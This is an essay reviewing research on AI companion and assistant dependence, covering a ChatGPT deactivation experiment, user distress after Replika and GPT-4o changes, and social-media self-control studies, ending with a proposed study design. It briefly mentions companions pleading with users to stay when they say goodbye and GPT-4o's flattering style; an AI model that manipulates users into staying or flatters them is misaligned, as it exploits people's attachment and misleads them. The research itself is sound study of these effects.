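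In written answers at the end, about 42% of the two-week group described better social interactions, another 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones. About 8% mentioned asking other people for something they would normally have got from AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. In the Character.AI panel, researchers looked for displacement among people who treated chatbots as company. In this study, 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. An assistant might therefore reduce people's contact with each other even if they never use it for company.

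Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 people answered another survey. The two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.30, so this is not good evidence that the effect had grown.

The two-week group also reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group (by 0.43 standard deviations). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. The records leave out other assistants and give imprecise estimates, so the self-reports could still be right. But people who have just gone two weeks without AI may want to believe they have cut down. If their use did return to normal, something other than reduced use must have kept their loneliness lower, such as a renewed habit of asking people for help.

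### Longer-standing users gained more

Loneliness fell by about 0.11 standard deviations more for each additional standard deviation of tenure. This implies almost no effect for someone whose account was one standard deviation newer than average, and a fall of about 0.21 standard deviations for someone whose account was one standard deviation older. Daily time spent on AI made no difference.

We would expect the opposite under the experience-good model, in which people who stay for years are the ones the product suits best and so should suffer most when they lose it. Zhao and colleagues found that, at least for loneliness, these long-term users benefited most from stopping. The researchers suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time, so that giving it up changes more of their day.

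If the harm came from a habit stock, heavy daily use should have added to that stock, and the study found no sign that it did. The results fit better with a gradual loss of contact, in which a user stops asking one colleague for advice and later stops asking another. Those contacts must have been fairly easy to recover if two weeks were enough to recover them, but restoring contact with a sister who has given up calling may take much longer.

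The researchers randomised who gave up AI, but not how long people had been using it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a break helped longer-standing users more, but much weaker evidence that long use was the reason. People who opened accounts early may differ from later users in age, occupation or social life. ChatGPT may also replace a lot of human contact for some people and very little for others. If the first group is more likely to keep using it, long-standing users would benefit more from a break even if nobody's use had changed over time.

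### How far to trust the result

Zhao and colleagues planned the study to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times as large as the one they found. Surveying people repeatedly made the estimate more precise than this suggests, but it still gave only moderate evidence of an effect (p = 0.028, with a significance threshold of 0.05). Significant estimates from studies with limited precision tend to be too large. If the true effect were 0.05, a study like this would find a significant fall in loneliness about one time in five, and only when chance raised the estimate to about 0.09 or more.

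Another concern is that 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Much of the difference is probably due to the bonus for going without AI, which was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. Suppose the break had no effect, and the people who left the two-week group were no different from those who stayed. Dropout alone could then produce the result only if loneliness fell by about 0.4 standard deviations more among people who left the one-day group than among those who stayed in it. That is a large difference, but people whose social lives are improving may well lose interest in surveys. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but they could adjust only for things they had measured.

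Participants also knew what they were giving up, and some probably expected to see more of their friends. But if they were only reporting what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, their mood scores would probably have improved too. Nearly one in five of the people in the two-week group who finished the study broke the rules, which would tend to make the estimate too small. OpenAI paid participants through a research grant but had no role in designing or analysing the study.

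The participants were also unusual in that all of them had said they would give up AI for $40 a week. A programmer who needs ChatGPT for work or someone who relies on it for comfort at night would probably have refused. Those who accepted probably included many who cared little about the product and some who wanted an excuse to cut down. Removing AI from everyone could have had a very different average effect.

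### Less lonely, but not necessarily better off

Willingness to accept is the smallest payment a person would accept to give up a product for a stated time. Economists often use it to measure how much a free product is worth to its users. If the measure is accurate, someone who would give up ChatGPT for $40 a week but not for $39 gets $40 of benefit from it each week.

Suppose ChatGPT saves a user two hours of work a week, which she values at $30. Without it, she talks to her colleagues more, which is worth $10 a week to her. During a two-week break, she would be less lonely but $20 a week worse off overall. If the extra contact were worth $50 a week, she would be $20 a week better off. In either case, she might ask for $30 a week to take part, because people may not think about the conversations they aren't having.

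A fall in loneliness after people lose access to a product therefore isn't enough to show that the product makes their lives worse. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in how long people worked, but people can get less done in the same number of hours. The lack of change in general wellbeing is consistent with small gains and losses that roughly cancelled out. Because AI assistants have benefits, the researchers don't recommend giving them up, and suggest designing them to encourage contact between people.

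At the follow-up, the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the break, so these results need repeating.

### Paid to leave Facebook, and happier away

Researchers have much more evidence about social media. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Participants became happier and spent more time offline, watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news. When the experiment ended, they used Facebook much less than before and asked for less money to give it up again.

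*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers offered some users $150 to stay away for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay away for the first week only, a design that Zhao and colleagues later borrowed. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for people who left Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they tested. The average change across the questions was equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

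Some participants let the researchers track their phones, and the results differed from those of earlier studies based on self-reports. Leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day, but total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram moved all of that time to other apps. The improvement in mood must therefore have come mostly from what people did on their phones, rather than from using them less. ChatGPT users' gains in contact were also self-reported, so they too might look smaller in better data.

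As in the ChatGPT experiment, heavier users did not benefit significantly more than lighter users from leaving the platforms. Allcott and colleagues also compared heavier and lighter users directly, as a survey researcher would. The results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, which is a reason for caution about the surveys of chatbot users.

One explanation for why people demand payment to leave a product and then feel better without it is that they value it for reasons other than mood. They may learn from Facebook about a cousin's wedding or a street closure, and reasonably accept slightly more anxiety in return. They may also be wrong about how leaving will feel. Participants asked for less money to give up Facebook after the 2018 experiment, which fits this second explanation, and the researchers suggest that standard measures may overstate what Facebook is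 worth to people.

But habit formation would also lower the price. In Becker and Murphy's model, a person with a large stock of past use gets more from each session, so she needs more money to stop. After four weeks away, the stock is smaller and she would ask for less, without having made a mistake either time. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to start. The product's real value was lower all along if people overestimate it, but if habit has raised their price, they may lose by leaving now even though they would have lost nothing by never joining.

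Social media users also have a reason to stay that chatbot users mostly lack. Someone who quits Facebook on her own misses what her friends post there, even if she would prefer that they all quit together. A companion is just as useful when nobody else has one. A bigger problem for chatbot users may be that someone who gives up her companion will find it harder to talk to her friends if they are all busy with their own companions.

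### When the company changes or removes the companion

Deactivation experiments leave out anyone who refuses the payment, but a company can take a product away from everyone at once, including people who would not have given it up for any sum. In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that had gone along with users' advances now replied "let's change the subject".

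*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the update with 9,721 from after it. Negative posts rose from an average of 23 a day to 141, and positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad, and 60 of them linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika.

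Negativity did not rise at the same time of year in 2022, or after another Replika update in 2023, so the change very probably caused the increase. But the number of posts per day also quadrupled, and people who were upset had more reason to post. We can therefore tell from the figures that some users were badly distressed, but not how many. The change also removed only one feature, and the rest of the app was still available.

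The same researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. On a 100-point scale, people who imagined that their companion had become cold rated their mourning at 51 on average, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. The option to return to the old version lowered the rating from 51 to 39. About seven weeks after removing the feature, Replika restored it to users who had joined before February.

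In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, which is an assistant rather than a companion app, and removed GPT-4o for most users. It brought GPT-4o back within days after protests. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts on X from nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many people objected to losing the choice as well as the model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they are weak evidence about the typical user.

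Complaints varied in a larger collection of posts from the same movement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyzed some 57,000 posts and found that about 30% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, while 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. A person can be angry at how a company treats its customers without depending on its product.

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Shortly before, OpenAI had said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that people were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold. If GPT-4o's users moved to a newer model, they would still count as retained ChatGPT users, whatever they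 felt they had lost.

Character.AI's limits on minors were different because the company imposed them to protect the users who lost access. In November 2025, it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after limiting them to two hours a day. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes users who supported protection for minors but felt they had lost something that helped them cope, and who wanted time to adjust. Nobody can be sure how many teenagers stopped. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), signing up with a false age is easy, and there is anecdotal evidence that young people still get in.

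Some teenagers had already left by choice. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that their most common reason for wanting to cut down was that they increasingly felt the app was harming their lives. Many stopped after making friends or starting a relationship. Their experience is a poor guide to what happens after a ban, because teenagers who lose access on a fixed date may have nothing to replace the chatbot with.

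### Thirty disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns across 30 such events on 19 platforms. The events included shutdowns, new models, age limits and shorter chat histories. In 20 cases, the company gave users no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no help with the change, such as a way to export their conversations.

For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after. They used discussions of films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for other things happening at the time. Anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and emotionally intense grief language all rose immediately after a typical disruption. Suicidal expression, loneliness and depression rose more when the change removed something users relied on for the relationship than when it removed only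 a convenient way to reach the chatbot.

Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the events. Unless a change cut off access completely, they included it only if users had reacted badly. This excluded trivial updates, but it also means the average shows how people respond to changes they dislike. Comparing more and less serious disruptions is more informative, though 19 events are few for examining four risk factors at once.

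Users who lose a companion often try to replace it. In July 2026, new Chinese rules on human-like AI services took effect, and several companies withdrew the companions that users had created. In *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), Yuan, Wang and colleagues studied discussions on the social network RedNote and found people moving their companions to other services or rebuilding them on their own computers. Users who had saved their old conversations could not always bring back the companion they remembered. A user's investment in a companion may therefore be harder to move than the saved conversations, because part of it depends on how a particular model talks.

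### Telling grief from withdrawal

Distress after a chatbot is taken away could mean that people have lost something that was good for them. It could also be withdrawal, the temporary suffering that comes from stopping a habit. Either kind of distress can be severe in the first week, so we can't tell which it is from how upset people are at that point.

How the distress changes over the following months is more informative. Suppose two users have the same score on the WHO-5, which runs from 0 to 100, when their companions disappear.

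| | Before | Day 3 | Week 4 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from a harmful habit | 56 | 40 | 56 | 64 |
| Grief over a companion that helped | 56 | 40 | 44 | 52 |

The first user recovers as her habit stock fades and ends up better off than before. How long this takes depends on the habit. Nicotine withdrawal mostly passes within a month, but in the earlier example of a chatbot habit, half of the stock remained after 35 days. The second user recovers more slowly, and unless she finds something else that helps as much, she remains slightly worse off than she was with the companion.

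These paths would be hard to recognise without a comparison group, since many people who start from a low point feel better six months later anyway. The same person could also go through both. Grief alone does not show that a relationship was good for someone. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married man who deleted a role-play app because it was taking up more and more of his time. He felt empty and broken afterwards, but he may still have been right to leave.

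Researchers can also learn what a user misses from what relieves her distress. Another chatbot with a similar manner should quickly help a user who misses the habit of chatting, but it may not help one who misses a particular companion, and seeing it could even make her feel worse. People who protested GPT-4o's removal could still talk to ChatGPT as much as they liked, so they were not simply missing the act of chatting. They might have missed a companion they knew, or GPT-4o's well-known flattering style. Testing whether an equally flattering model with a different personality relieves such distress would help to separate these explanations.

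Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a change was reversible could get stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while people who ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure. This is consistent with the finding that an option to go back reduces mourning, because a working option restores the companion, whereas a rumour that the company might relent may only keep people waiting. When people don't know whether a removal is permanent, prolonged distress could therefore come from that uncertainty.

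None of the studies of unplanned removals lasted long enough to distinguish the two paths. The posts Lai studied cover nine days, and Do and colleagues stopped 14 days after each event. The Replika data end with February 2023, so the negativity found to last nearly a month was measured for little longer than that. These studies also followed forums rather than individuals. Someone who recovers in two weeks will probably stop posting about her loss, and those still posting in the third month will be the ones who have not recovered. The average post could therefore stay just as sad while most of the people who had posted were getting better.

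## Experiments that measure habit and self-control

Taking a chatbot away shows how people get on without it, but not whether they had been using it more than they wanted to. To find that out, researchers can offer users a way to limit their use and see whether they take it. No published study appears to have done this with a chatbot. The best model for such a study is the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which measured habit and self-control separately among social media users.

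### How the phone experiment worked

In spring 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the study's topic. Participants installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

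A randomly chosen quarter of participants got a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it began. A separate random draw gave 60% of participants the option to set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Depending on a further draw, the participant could then get more time immediately, after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

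The researchers also asked participants several times to predict their future use, after telling them how much they had used the six apps in the previous three weeks. Participants could earn a small reward for accurate predictions.

| What the researchers did | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paid people to cut down for three weeks | Response to a price | 56 minutes a day less (39%) |
| Stopped paying | Habit | 19 minutes a day less for three weeks, then 12 for the next three |
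| Announced the payment early | Planning ahead for the habit | 5 minutes a day less, possibly by chance |
| Offered time limits | Self-control problems | 22 minutes a day less (16%) over 12 weeks |
| Offered money to give up the limits | Awareness of self-control problems | People would forgo $4.20 to keep them for three weeks |
| Asked for predictions | Naivety | People underestimated their use by 6 minutes a day (4%) |

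Allcott and colleagues note that people who spend less time on social media may let their online connections lapse, which leaves them with less to come back to. This could explain why use stayed lower after the payments stopped, even without a drop in craving.

Participants foresaw these lasting effects but did little to prepare for them. Under the rational model, they would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day before the bonus began, to make the paid weeks easier. They cut it by only 2 minutes a day in the second half of the wait, when preparing would have helped most. Allcott and colleagues attribute the small reduction to projection bias.

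Of the people who could set limits, 89% at some point had one below their previous use, and 78% still had such a limit in the final three weeks. If everyone had kept strictly to these limits, phone use would have fallen by 53 minutes a day. Use of the six apps fell by only 22 minutes a day, mainly because people extended their limits, and about half of those 22 minutes went to other apps.

About 58% of participants would forgo at least some money to keep their limits, which suggests they knew they had a self-control problem. The limits improved a combined score for addiction and wellbeing two to three times as much among participants who, at the start, had shown more interest in cutting down or more signs of addiction. Wellbeing on its own rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. People can therefore overuse a product, know that they do, and be only slightly happier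 after a few weeks of using it less.

### From 22 minutes to 48

The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use comes from a model, which adds the effect of habit to the effect of the limits. In the model, a share ρ of the habit stock and of current use carries over to the next three-week period, and each unit of stock raises use by λ. The payment cut use by 56 minutes, and use was still 19 minutes lower in the following period, so

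λρ = 19 / 56 = 0.34

The 12 minutes in the period after that show how quickly the habit fades:

ρ = 12 / 19 − 19 / 56 = 0.29

With unrounded data, the researchers get a ρ of 0.30 and a λ of 1.15. Suppose, then, that someone permanently loses the temptation behind 24 minutes of daily use, which was the effect of the limits in their first three weeks. Her habit stock shrinks, which lowers her use, which shrinks the stock further. In the long run, her use falls by

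24 / (1 − λρ / (1 − ρ)) = 24 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

and 48 minutes is 31% of 153.

The 24-minute estimate is right only if the limits removed all temptation and had no other effect. People often extended their limits, so some temptation probably remained, which would make the estimate too low. Most of the researchers' alternative estimates are higher. But a limit can also block use that a person would have wanted on reflection. If that happened often, 24 minutes would be too high.

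The calculation also assumes that a habit fades in the same way whether a payment or a limit reduces use. The experiment's results cast doubt on this. With these values, the effect of the limits should have grown to about 41 minutes a day by the last three weeks, but in the final week it was 19 minutes. Allcott and colleagues note the conflict and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to prices and to self-control tools. Until someone runs a longer trial, the directly measured 16% is much safer to rely on than the 31%.

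The same model gives a dollar estimate of the loss from temptation. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so a payment of about $1.09 an hour would cut it by 24 minutes. The last of those 24 minutes are worth $1.09 an hour less than whatever else the person could do, and the first are worth almost the same, so the average loss is half of $1.09 an hour. For 24 minutes a day, this comes to $0.22, or $4.62 over three weeks. The estimate is more credible because it is close to the $4.20 that participants would forgo to keep the limits, a figure from a different part of the experiment.

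In their June 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues still attribute about a third of social media use to self-control problems, but they emphasise that people differ widely. They estimate that these problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They therefore prefer adjustable tools over uniform restrictions. They also caution that the data come from the start of the pandemic, before short videos spread across social media, and that none of the participants were under 18.

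The brief distinguishes addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both increase use, but people choosing in advance would want to restrict their future use of an addictive feature and allow themselves more of an engaging one. This test would be useful for companion chatbots. For example, many users might choose in advance to keep a companion's memory of their lives and turn off its pleas for them to stay when they say goodbye.

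### Wanting a limit, or just saying yes

People may accept a commitment device because they misunderstand it, or because they think the researchers want them to. Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019) with 1,248 members of an American gym. Participants chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so its only attraction is the push to exercise. About half (49%) chose it, which looks like strong evidence that they knew they had a self-control problem.

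But the researchers also offered people $80 on the condition that they go to the gym *fewer* than a certain number of times. Depending on the number, 27–34% accepted, although very few gym members can need help staying away. In the final version of the study, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. Whether people took a contract had little to do with how severe their self-control problems were, and people who learned that gym members tend to overestimate their attendance became less likely to want a contract.

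Even random mistakes can make commitment contracts look more popular than they are. Suppose 5% of people want a contract, and everyone has a 10% chance of ticking the wrong box. Then 4.5% of people will choose the contract because they want it, and another 9.5% will choose it by mistake, so demand will appear to be 14%.

Carrera and colleagues prefer to measure how much people would pay for a reward for each gym visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she would pay $10 for it, the additional $2 is what she would pay to make herself go more often. Some people will answer too high and others too low, but these errors tend to cancel out in the average. By this measure, gym members did on average want to change their own behaviour.

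Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants set limits and kept them for up to 12 weeks, rather than making a single choice about an unfamiliar contract. Participants who used the limits most also tended to report more addiction and a stronger wish to cut down, a link that was absent in the gym study. When the researchers estimated self-control problems from how participants valued the bonus, much as Carrera and colleagues recommend, the estimates were even larger.

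The last point is the most persuasive. The 22-minute fall in use can't settle the dispute, because a limit set by mistake or out of politeness also closes the app. People would probably not stay confused for 12 weeks, but they might keep trying to be good participants. The surveys also guided people in choosing limits that matched their ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect the limits would have had less effect without this guidance. Only 5% of the people who took the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use. In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2025), about 25% of the players offered voluntary limits used them.

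People who want a commitment device don't always benefit from one. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took the contracts to exercise more lost $8 to $19 on average, largely because many fell short and forfeited the $80. *When Commitment Fails* reports a savings experiment in which people chose their own penalties for missing a payment, and 55% defaulted. A phone limit carries no fine, so choosing one by mistake does much less harm.

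People can also err by committing too little. Ek and Samahita (2022) gave people a tedious online task with YouTube videos available as a distraction, and let them pay for a chance to have the videos removed. Many overestimated how much they needed the videos removed, but the total harm was greater among those who paid too little.

### How strict a limit should be

Users can easily ignore a weak limit. Apple's Screen Time, for example, lets people dismiss a limit as soon as they reach it. But a strict limit may stop users when they have a good reason to continue, and they may then abandon limits altogether. *SwitchTube* (2026), which presents a tool for controlling video use, calls finding the right level of strictness a universal challenge.

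Allcott and colleagues are now analysing the delays in their experiment to see whether a short wait is a good compromise. If temptation fades within a few minutes, a user who has to wait that long before continuing is deciding about a time when she will feel less tempted. She can still return to the app if she needs it. The option to continue matters more for a companion chatbot than for Instagram, because a user might reach the limit while talking about suicide.

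### What purchases reveal

Payment records can reveal self-control problems without an experiment if customers' choices of what to buy show their plans. In Bao's study of an 80-part drama, the first nine episodes were free and viewers paid for the rest with prepaid tokens. The smallest package cost $4.99 and covered about seven and a half episodes, while the largest cost $29.99 and covered the whole series. A viewer who planned to finish should have bought the largest, because buying the smallest each time she ran out would take ten packages and cost $49.90.

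One viewer kept buying the smallest package but finished the series in a single night, so the reason can't have been to spread the cost over several paydays. Among viewers who bought tokens, 39% spent more than they needed to, and the average overpayment was $5.51. Of those who bought the smallest package between episodes 10 and 70, only 31% stopped when those tokens ran out.

To allow for viewers who were still deciding whether they liked the drama, Bao calculated how buying the next size up would have changed what people spent. Early in the series, it would have cost them more on average, because many soon stopped watching. Between episodes 40 and 70, it would have saved them money, on average $2.62 in the last ten of those episodes and 30 cents or less before that. Each of these averages comes from fewer than 100 viewers, so the test is much weaker evidence than the overall gap between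 intended and actual viewing.

Estimates of the harm depend heavily on the model. In an earlier version, the average viewer gained $0.21 from the series. The model in Bao's May 2026 slides, which accounts for viewers learning how much they like the drama, shows an average loss of $0.25. The estimated length of temptation also rose, from 6.6 minutes to 11.2 in the newer abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). The estimate that viewers watched 82% more than intended is the same in every version because it comes directly from their purchases. Bao acknowledges that the data can't show whether the cause is present bias, inertia or a habit that viewers failed to foresee.

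Researchers could look for similar patterns in chatbot subscriptions. If a companion app costs $15 a month or $90 a year, a user who renews every month for a year pays $180, perhaps because she expected each month to be her last. She might also have paid monthly as a precaution, worried that the company would change her companion, as Replika did. Or she may have liked the app more than she expected, in which case her payments would show that she stayed longer than she had planned, but not that she regretted it.

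### What may not carry over to chatbots

The most similar chatbot study is the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Its follow-up resembled the habit test in the phone experiment but gave no clear answer, because people's own reports didn't match their ChatGPT records. The experiment also paid people a fixed amount to give up AI completely, so it can't show which hours of use they value least, as a payment for each hour given up could.

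*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) reviews gentler ways of slowing users down, including a message that interrupts them after 20 minutes to ask whether they want to continue. A user who says yes might be giving in to temptation or finishing something useful. A limit she set the day before is more informative, because it records what she wanted when she was not in the middle of a conversation. Some users already delete their apps as a commitment device, but Shen and colleagues found that how helpful people considered such strategies depended on the type of addiction.

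A chatbot version of the phone experiment might find less habit. Part of the lasting effect on social media use could come from users losing touch with other people, whereas a companion can resume the conversation after three weeks as if nothing had happened. But the results might better predict what would happen if everybody cut down. Social media's appeal depends on how many other people use it, and an experiment on 2,000 users misses most of that effect, while a companion's appeal doesn't depend on how many other people use one.

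Users' attachment to their companions creates another difficulty. Someone paid to stay away from her companion for three weeks might miss it and then talk to it more than before. In the phone experiment's model, this would look like the opposite of a habit, though it could be a sign of strong attachment. The most attached users might also refuse to take part, as in deactivation experiments.

The main problem with time limits on an assistant such as ChatGPT is that people also use it for work. In Zhao and colleagues' sample, 53% used it for productivity at least once a day. A limit on the whole app would block help with a spreadsheet as well as a late-night conversation, so a user who wanted to cut down only on the conversations might set a loose limit or none, and researchers would underestimate her self-control problem. They would need limits that apply only to certain hours or kinds of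 conversation.

Minutes may be the wrong thing to limit. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI used chatbots more often than others, but not for significantly longer at a time. Someone who had resolved to write her own emails might break that resolution 20 times a day, for a minute each time, without reaching a daily limit of half an hour.

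## Data that would separate benefit from dependence

A company learns very little about whether a user is dependent from the fact that she has stayed for a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of an app's 1,000 new users are or will become dependent, and that 70% of them stay for a year, compared with 50% of the other 900. Then 520 users stay, and 70 of them are dependent. The chance that a retained user is dependent is therefore 13.5%, compared with 10% for all new users.

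A second sign could add much more information than retention does. Suppose that 60% of dependent users repeatedly override time limits they have set for themselves, and 15% of other users do, so the sign is four times as common among dependent users. Among the 520 users who stayed, 42 dependent users and about 68 others would show it. A retained user who shows the sign would then have a 38% probability of being dependent, compared with about 7% for one who doesn't. If the user also showed another sign of the same strength, the 38% would rise to 71%.

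These figures hold only if users who stay are no more likely to show the second sign than users who leave, both among dependent users and among everyone else. Opening the app every day would not meet this condition, because daily users are also more likely to stay.

Nobody knows how much more common any such sign is among dependent chatbot users than among other users. To find out, researchers would need to identify dependence without relying on the sign itself, and experiments could help them do that.

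### Seven tests and six models

The table shows what six models predict for an established user of a companion chatbot. Each column describes a pure case. Only the users in the rational habit and projection bias columns form a habit, and the user in the displacement column doesn't notice that she is losing touch with people.

| Test | Sorting on real value | Rational habit | Present bias | Projection bias | Wanting without liking | Displacement |
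|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice: use before an announced future limit | No change | Falls in advance | No change | Little or no change | No change | No change |
| Limit: uptake of binding limits | No | No | Yes, if aware of the problem | No | Yes, if aware of the problem | No |
| Forecast: predicted against actual use | Accurate | Accurate | Too low, if unaware | Too low while the habit grows | Too low, if unaware | Accurate |
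| Persistence: use after a paid break | Back at once | Lower, then recovers | Back at once | Lower, then recovers | Back once cues return | Lower if friends return |
| Price: payment she would accept for a break, before and after one | Same | Falls | Same | Falls further | Same, but higher just after a cue | Falls if friends return |
| Contact: wellbeing and human contact during a break | Worse off, similar contact | Worse off, mostly at first | Worse off, though a partial limit would help | Worse off at first, then better than she expected | Craving, but little pleasure lost | More contact, perhaps better off |
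| Liking: enjoyment per session as her tenure grows | Flat | Rises or falls | Flat | Rises or falls | Flat or falling, while the urge grows | Flat |

The next table marks the tests that best separate each pair of models.

| | Rational habit | Present bias | Projection bias | Wanting without liking | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting on real value | Notice, Persistence, Price | Limit, Forecast | Persistence, Price | Limit, Liking | Contact |
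| Rational habit | | Notice, Limit, Persistence | Notice, Forecast | Notice, Limit | Notice, Contact |
| Present bias | | | Limit, Persistence | Liking | Limit, Contact |
| Projection bias | | | | Limit, Persistence | Contact |
| Wanting without liking | | | | | Limit, Contact, Liking |

Real users will show a mix of these effects. Someone can have a habit, a self-control problem and less contact with family, so the tests are more useful for measuring how strong each effect is than for choosing a single explanation. Displacement can occur alongside any of the other effects, and only the contact test detects it reliably.

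### The pairs that are hardest to separate

Rational habit and projection bias look alike after a break, because the habit has faded either way. They differ most clearly before the break, when only someone with a rational habit plans ahead and prepares for it. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) found this kind of preparation in rural India, where they gave households soap dispensers with timed sensors and told some of them that monitoring would begin later. Those households started washing their hands more before the monitoring began. Participants in the phone experiment barely prepared at all, perhaps because people think harder about a habit they are trying to build than about one they have drifted into.

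A user who learns that she will lose her companion chatbot in three weeks may talk to it more to make the most of the time left, which would hide any cutting down in preparation for the loss. Researchers could use timing to tell the two apart, since a farewell should raise use mostly in the last few days, while preparation should lower it gradually. They could also announce a limit on use instead of a full loss of access, which would give her less reason to say goodbye.

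Present bias is hard to distinguish from sorting when users are unaware of it, because neither kind of user wants a limit. The main evidence is then users' forecasts of their own use. To check whether people were just guessing carelessly, Allcott and colleagues randomly varied the reward for an accurate forecast between $1 and $5. The larger reward made forecasts slightly more precise, but people underestimated their use by as much as before. Changing their use to match their forecasts would have spoiled the test, but people didn't do this.

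For users who are aware of a problem, the limit test needs a check for people who would accept any offer. Following Carrera and colleagues, researchers could also offer a contract that rewards *more* chatting and use the share who accept as a rough measure of noise. They could also test whether people value a bonus for cutting down at more than they expect to earn from it. In the phone experiment, 24% of participants said they had favoured the bonus because they wanted an incentive to use their phones less.

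Present bias and wanting without liking both lead people to accept limits, so researchers have to ask about enjoyment to tell them apart. Kirk and colleagues had people rate the chatbot after every conversation and their mood before and after it. Averaged over the month, warm versions left people about 2.5 points happier than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the improvement in mood from the warm versions shrank by 0.12 points with each conversation. Researchers could collect the same ratings from established users for a year. They would also have to ask users, at random moments when they were not chatting, how much they wanted to chat. Because a question about the app can make people want to use it, it should appear among questions about several other activities.

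### One study that combines the tests

A study to separate benefit from dependence could take most of its design from the phone experiment and the ChatGPT deactivation experiment. Half of the participants would be in their first three months of using a companion chatbot, and half would have used one for more than a year. The researchers would assign people to groups separately within each level of tenure and use, as Zhao and colleagues did, so that the groups start out alike.

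The study would also include people who have left. For each long-standing user, the researchers would survey someone who joined in the same month, used the app for at least a month and then stopped. The researchers would only follow these people, because offering them a free return would be hard to justify if some of them quit because the app was harming them. They would also keep surveying new users who leave during the study, in case the app harms people who then disappear from its records.

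Participants would be randomly assigned twice, independently. In the first assignment, half would take a paid three-week break from the chatbot, and the rest would take a one-day break. In the second, half could set daily limits on their use, with any change taking effect the next day.

| Weeks | What happens | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Everyone chats as usual, forecasts their use and names a price for a three-week break | Forecast, Price |
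| 4–6 | People learn which break they will take, and half can start setting limits | Notice, Limit |
| 7–9 | The breaks take place | Contact |
| 10–15 | Everyone can chat again and names a new price | Persistence, Price |
| 16–52 | Limits remain available, with a short survey every three months | Limit, Liking |

Participants should name their first price before they know which group they are in, and both prices should be for a break that starts a week later. To encourage honest answers, the researchers would carry out the choices of a few randomly selected participants. Allcott and colleagues did this for 0.2% of their participants, so it costs very little.

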